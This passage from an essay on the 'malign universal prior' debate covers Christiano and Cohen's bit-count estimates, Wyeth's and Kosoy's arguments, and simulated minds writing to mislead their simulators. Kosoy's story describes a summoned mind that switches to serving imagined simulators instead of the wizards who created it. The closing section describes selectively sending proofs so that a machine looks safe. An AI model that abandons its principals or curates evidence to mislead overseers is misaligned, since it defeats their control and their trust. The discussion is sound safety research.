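With 3⁸⁰ equally likely rules, any method of guessing has about a 2⁻¹²⁷ chance of being right. Greater intelligence doesn't improve a civilisation's odds, because there is no evidence to reason from.

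Cohen also doubted that sensible minds would guess at all. Suppose one bet pays 0.9 for certain and another pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. Nobody sensible would toss a coin to decide whether the second bet pays 1 and then act as if they knew. If the inhabitants influence the prior only by making wild guesses and acting on them with complete confidence, the program needs extra bits to select the worlds in which they behave so strangely. Most of the influence then comes from those bits, and very little from the inhabitants' intelligence.

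The inhabitants have one piece of evidence, their own existence. If they believe they exist only because their world keeps predicting somebody's data, they should infer that its output has been correct so far. Cohen thought that most of them would then want to leave everything alone, because a wrong prediction might end their world. They should also doubt that the output comes from a simple, conspicuous place that they could control with little effort. If it did, a much simpler program could probably produce the same data without them.

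### The comparison with a camera

Christiano accepted the bound on guessing but denied that it settled the matter. None of Cohen's 3⁸⁰ rules would read the data from an ordinary camera. That data might be stored in the magnetisation of a small part of a hard drive on a moving planet, so a program needs many more instructions to read it. The intended explanation of the reader's data therefore also has an improbable output rule, and the question is which improbable rule has more weight.

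He argued that the inhabitants could ignore most output rules, because those rules produce rubbish whatever anyone does. They could cover many of the remaining rules at once by making the same sequence available in several forms. They would also choose features that are easy to specify, whereas the people who built the camera gave no thought to how a Turing machine might find it.

Suppose the laws of the inhabitants' world and the reader's world take equally many bits to specify. The rules that the inhabitants can serve have a combined weight of 2⁻⁶⁰, while the rule that reads one particular camera has a weight of 2⁻⁹⁰. The inhabitants pick one of about a million important sequences at random to imitate, so each sequence gets about 2⁻²⁰ of their combined weight. They therefore reproduce the reader's data with a weight of 2⁻⁸⁰, which is 1,024 times the weight of the camera's rule. If the camera's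 rule had a weight of 2⁻⁷⁰ instead, it would outweigh the inhabitants' imitation by the same factor.

The symmetry between 0 and 1 makes little difference to this comparison. If an output rule flips every bit of the inhabitants' sequence, the result doesn't match the reader's data from the start, and the reader discards that program. This halves the inhabitants' weight, but it also halves the camera's, because half of the rules that read the camera flip its bits too.

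Christiano replied that inhabitants who had to guess would choose whatever strategy worked best, so they could do no worse than by guessing at random. They would not have to commit much to the project. If their combined weight is 1,000 times that of the intended program, they control 99.9 per cent of the prediction. If they act with a probability of only one in a hundred, they lose about 7 bits but still control 91 per cent. He also thought that output could begin long after life had evolved, as a camera's data begin only once somebody builds the camera. The inhabitants would then have nothing to lose by changing the output.

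### How the exchange ended

Cohen came to accept that the inhabitants' ignorance was not quite total. If they write a particular string of 1,000 bits somewhere in their world, the output is more likely to contain it, because a simple output rule might read that string. He still thought this gave them very little control.

His strongest remaining argument was that the prior also contains programs that select important data sequences directly. Such a program could get the benefit of the anthropic update without containing any minds that might later mislead the reader. He compared the two routes by estimating how many bits each step needs. He gave each estimate as a range, with a 50 per cent chance that another hour of thought would leave his estimate inside it.

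| Step | Estimate (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Minds with aims emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| Output has not yet begun | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control it | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate important sequences | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to mislead the reader later | 5 | 1–12 |
| All five steps | 96 | |
| A program selects important sequences directly | 30 | 18–100 |

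On these figures, the direct program is 66 bits shorter and has about 70 billion billion times as much weight. Christiano answered that a single program could replace the first three steps by searching many worlds for features that minds could have arranged for a reader. Cohen agreed that this would save many bits, and even without that change he lowered his estimate for the third step from 40 bits to 25.

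Christiano and Cohen then disagreed about whether it takes fewer bits to describe "data on which an important decision depends" or "a message that somebody left for a reader". Christiano thought the message was extremely likely to be easier to describe. Cohen's first impression was that the two were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. They also disagreed about how many civilisations would try to mislead a reader. Cohen's last two steps imply about one in a million, which Christiano found surprisingly low but not indefensible.

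Nobody has settled these questions, and it is hard to see how anyone could without writing the programs. A 15-bit difference in program length changes the odds by a factor of about 33,000, and the choice of universal machine could change the lengths by more than 15 bits. Christiano's comparison with the camera rebuts the claim that the inhabitants can have no influence, but not the point about direct programs, which don't have to find a particular camera either.

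### A prior that nobody inside can calculate

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raised a different problem in 2024. The inhabitants of a computable world cannot calculate the universal prior or simulate anyone who does, so they can only simulate readers who use a computable approximation. Influence over the true prior is useless to them if nobody they can understand uses it, and they may be unable to influence the approximation.

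A practical approximation has to return an answer in a reasonable time, so it will usually favour fast programs. A program that simulates a whole universe until life evolves, and then continues while the inhabitants simulate other universes, is extremely slow. If a reader stops every program after 10³⁰ steps, and life in the simulated universe first appears after 10⁶⁰ steps, the inhabitants cannot affect any output that reader sees.

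Self-reference adds to the difficulty. To find out what the reader will see, the inhabitants might simulate the reader's world, including the reader's simulation of their own world. This copy of their world runs more slowly than the original, as in Wolpert's self-simulating universe. If it runs a thousand times slower, then by the inhabitants' year 1,000,000 it will have reached only the year 1,000, and they will see what they did that year too late to change it.

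Defenders reply that the inhabitants do not need to simulate everything, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust without simulating the whole government. This is a fair reply about general tendencies, but the inhabitants also have to reproduce the reader's data bit by bit, and they could not work out what a particular sensor recorded from a general understanding of politics. Christiano accepted in an earlier discussion that exact simulations of history might take a very large amount of computation. He thought this could make the real prior harmless once it is updated on real data, though it would not protect readers who cannot tell an exact history from an approximate one.

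Another reply uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. It avoids contradictions by answering at random when necessary. If the inhabitants always do the opposite of what it predicts, the only consistent prediction is an even chance of each action, which carries no information. If they do whatever it predicts, several predictions may be consistent, and nothing in the set-up determines which one it gives. A defender pointed out that some information might still get through. If only two of 2¹⁰⁰ possible actions are consistent, the oracle has narrowed the possibilities by 99 bits. It is unclear whether the inhabitants could use this to send a chosen message, because nobody in the discussion produced a formal model.

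Xu suggests that if civilisations everywhere realise the prior is dangerous, none will use it for important decisions, so there might be no readers worth misleading. The exceptions would be civilisations that start using a close approximation of the prior before they notice the problem.

### Limits on reaching the output

Even inhabitants who knew the output rule might be unable to use it. In the Game of Life, one of the simplest rules reads a single cell at every step from the beginning. By the time intelligent life appears, that cell has already produced an enormous amount of output that nobody chose. The places that are easiest to specify may also be too far away for the inhabitants ever to affect, as most of our own universe is for us.

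Christiano replies that the camera has the same problem, because its data also begin late and come from an awkward place. A late start can take few bits to specify if it falls on a round number such as 10¹⁰⁰, but this helps only if the inhabitants are still there when the output begins.

Speed is another limit. If the rule reads a cell at every step, the inhabitants have no time to calculate the next bit between readings. Xu suggests that they could calculate the bits beforehand, but acknowledges that physics may not allow anyone to control a cell that quickly. In that case, they would have to use slower outputs that take more bits to specify.

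Civilisations that tried to influence a decision in this way would also have to give up computing power they could use for something else. If many civilisations with opposing aims tried to influence the same decision, their efforts might cancel out. Xu doubts this, because one simple world could outweigh all the others that care about a given decision. A hundred equally simple worlds might also each act with a probability of 1 per cent, which would give each a hundredth of the influence. They would have to cooperate without communicating and be right about how many of them there are.

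### Why Wyeth partly changed his mind

Cole Wyeth had been sceptical of Christiano's argument because he thought the universal prior's inferences were correct. If the prior assigns a high probability to being in a simulation whose owners may interfere, he reasoned, then perhaps we should too, in which case there is no error for anyone to exploit. He partly changed his mind in 2025 after conversations with Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and other researchers.

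He now thinks there is an error. Under the prior, data could come from anywhere in a world, including the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The prior doesn't include the assumption that the data come from sensors attached to something that thinks, even though anything that makes predictions about our universe must be part of it. As a result, the thinker's special position counts as a surprising fact that needs an explanation.

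Human brains have a total mass of about 10¹⁰ kilograms, compared with 2 × 10³⁰ for the solar system. If data came from a random kilogram of the solar system, the chance that it was in a human brain would be about one in 2 × 10²⁰, or 67 bits. A world whose inhabitants care only about influencing decision-makers explains this fact without using any of those bits. It has the advantage if its laws and the rest of its output rule take fewer bits to specify than it saves. However, a program might express a phrase such as "somewhere with intelligent life" in far fewer than 67 bits, which would reduce the saving.

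Vanessa Kosoy made a similar argument in a comment on Xu's essay, with a story about wizards who summon a powerful mind to save their world. The mind understands the world's physics but cannot explain why it is the summoned being rather than a milkmaid or a patch of seawater. It concludes that simulators must have chosen its point of view, and starts to serve them instead of the wizards. Kosoy thinks any powerful reasoner could make this mistake if it prefers simple explanations and treats its own observations as the only thing to explain. If she is right, replacing the universal prior with a speed prior would not remove the problem.

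Wyeth still thinks the prior is probably harmless in practice. The other world has to be simple and develop life, and its inhabitants have to care about distant readers, predict their circumstances and coordinate with similar worlds. The hypothesis also loses weight whenever an important decision passes without interference. If it assigns interference a probability of one half each time, ten uneventful decisions reduce its weight by a factor of 1,024. The minds can avoid this loss by waiting for one particular decision, but specifying that decision may take extra bits.

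He compares the argument to a claim that we must have a creator who is interested in us, because otherwise it would be surprising that we are conscious beings and not rocks. Most people would see the gap in that reasoning. Wyeth's revised view is that the universal prior would give it more weight than it deserves.

### When inhabitants write for a reader

Ordinary simulators face a version of the same problem. They can use a simulated world as evidence about their own only if they understand how its output was produced. The output is a neutral sample of what happens in worlds of that kind as long as the inhabitants don't consider who might read it. If the inhabitants start writing for a reader, the output also depends on what they want that reader to believe or do.

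Suppose simulators run 1,000 worlds to find out whether a certain kind of treaty lasts for a century. It lasts in 300 of them. The simulators rely on a report by a historian in each world instead of checking directly. Honest historians are right 95 per cent of the time. Other historians have guessed that simulators will read their work and want the simulators to adopt the treaty, so they always report that it lasted. These historians are equally common in worlds where it lasted and worlds where it failed.

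| Historians who write for the simulators | Reports that the treaty lasted | Share of those reports that are true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 320 | 89% |
| 40% | 592 | 49% |
| All | 1,000 | 30% |

In the last row, a report that the treaty lasted has a likelihood ratio of 1, because the historian would have written it in either case. The simulators learn from the report what the historians want, but nothing about treaties.

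The simulators could instead ignore the reports and check whether armies crossed the border. The inhabitants cannot change that record by lying, but they can change what happens. Suppose that in 40 per cent of the worlds people keep the treaty because they believe simulators are watching. The treaty then lasts in all 400 of those worlds and in 180 of the other 600, or 580 in all. The record is accurate for every world, but 58 per cent is too high an estimate for people who do not think anyone is watching, whose rate is still 30 per cent. If the simulators knew which worlds had been influenced, they could leave them out.

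Events are usually harder to manipulate than testimony, since writing a false sentence takes almost no effort, while keeping the peace for a century may require real sacrifices. But a civilisation that cared enough about the reader might make those sacrifices, as Christiano's simulated minds do.

Keeping only the worlds that match the simulators' records can make this problem worse. Suppose one world in 10,000 contains minds who know those records and deliberately reproduce them, while other worlds match by chance one time in a million. After the simulators discard every world that does not match, about 99 per cent of those left are deliberate imitations. A close match is normally a reason to trust a world's forecasts, but here it mostly shows that minds in that world wanted the simulators to read their output.

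Simulators can protect themselves by making their choices hard to predict, for example by deciding at random, after a run has finished, which events to examine. Xu similarly proposes letting precise historical details determine the choice of machine for the universal prior, which would make it hard for distant minds to work out which version a reader uses. Cohen's objection is also stronger when the choices are unpredictable, because inhabitants cannot target a feature if they have no idea that anyone will read it. But inhabitants would think first of the features that are easiest to read, such as texts addressed to the simulators.

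Some testimony, such as a mathematical proof that simulators can check, remains useful whatever the simulated minds want. But the minds still choose which proofs to send. If they know of 50 theorems that make a machine look safe and one that reveals a fatal flaw, they can send only the 50, and every line the simulators check will be correct.
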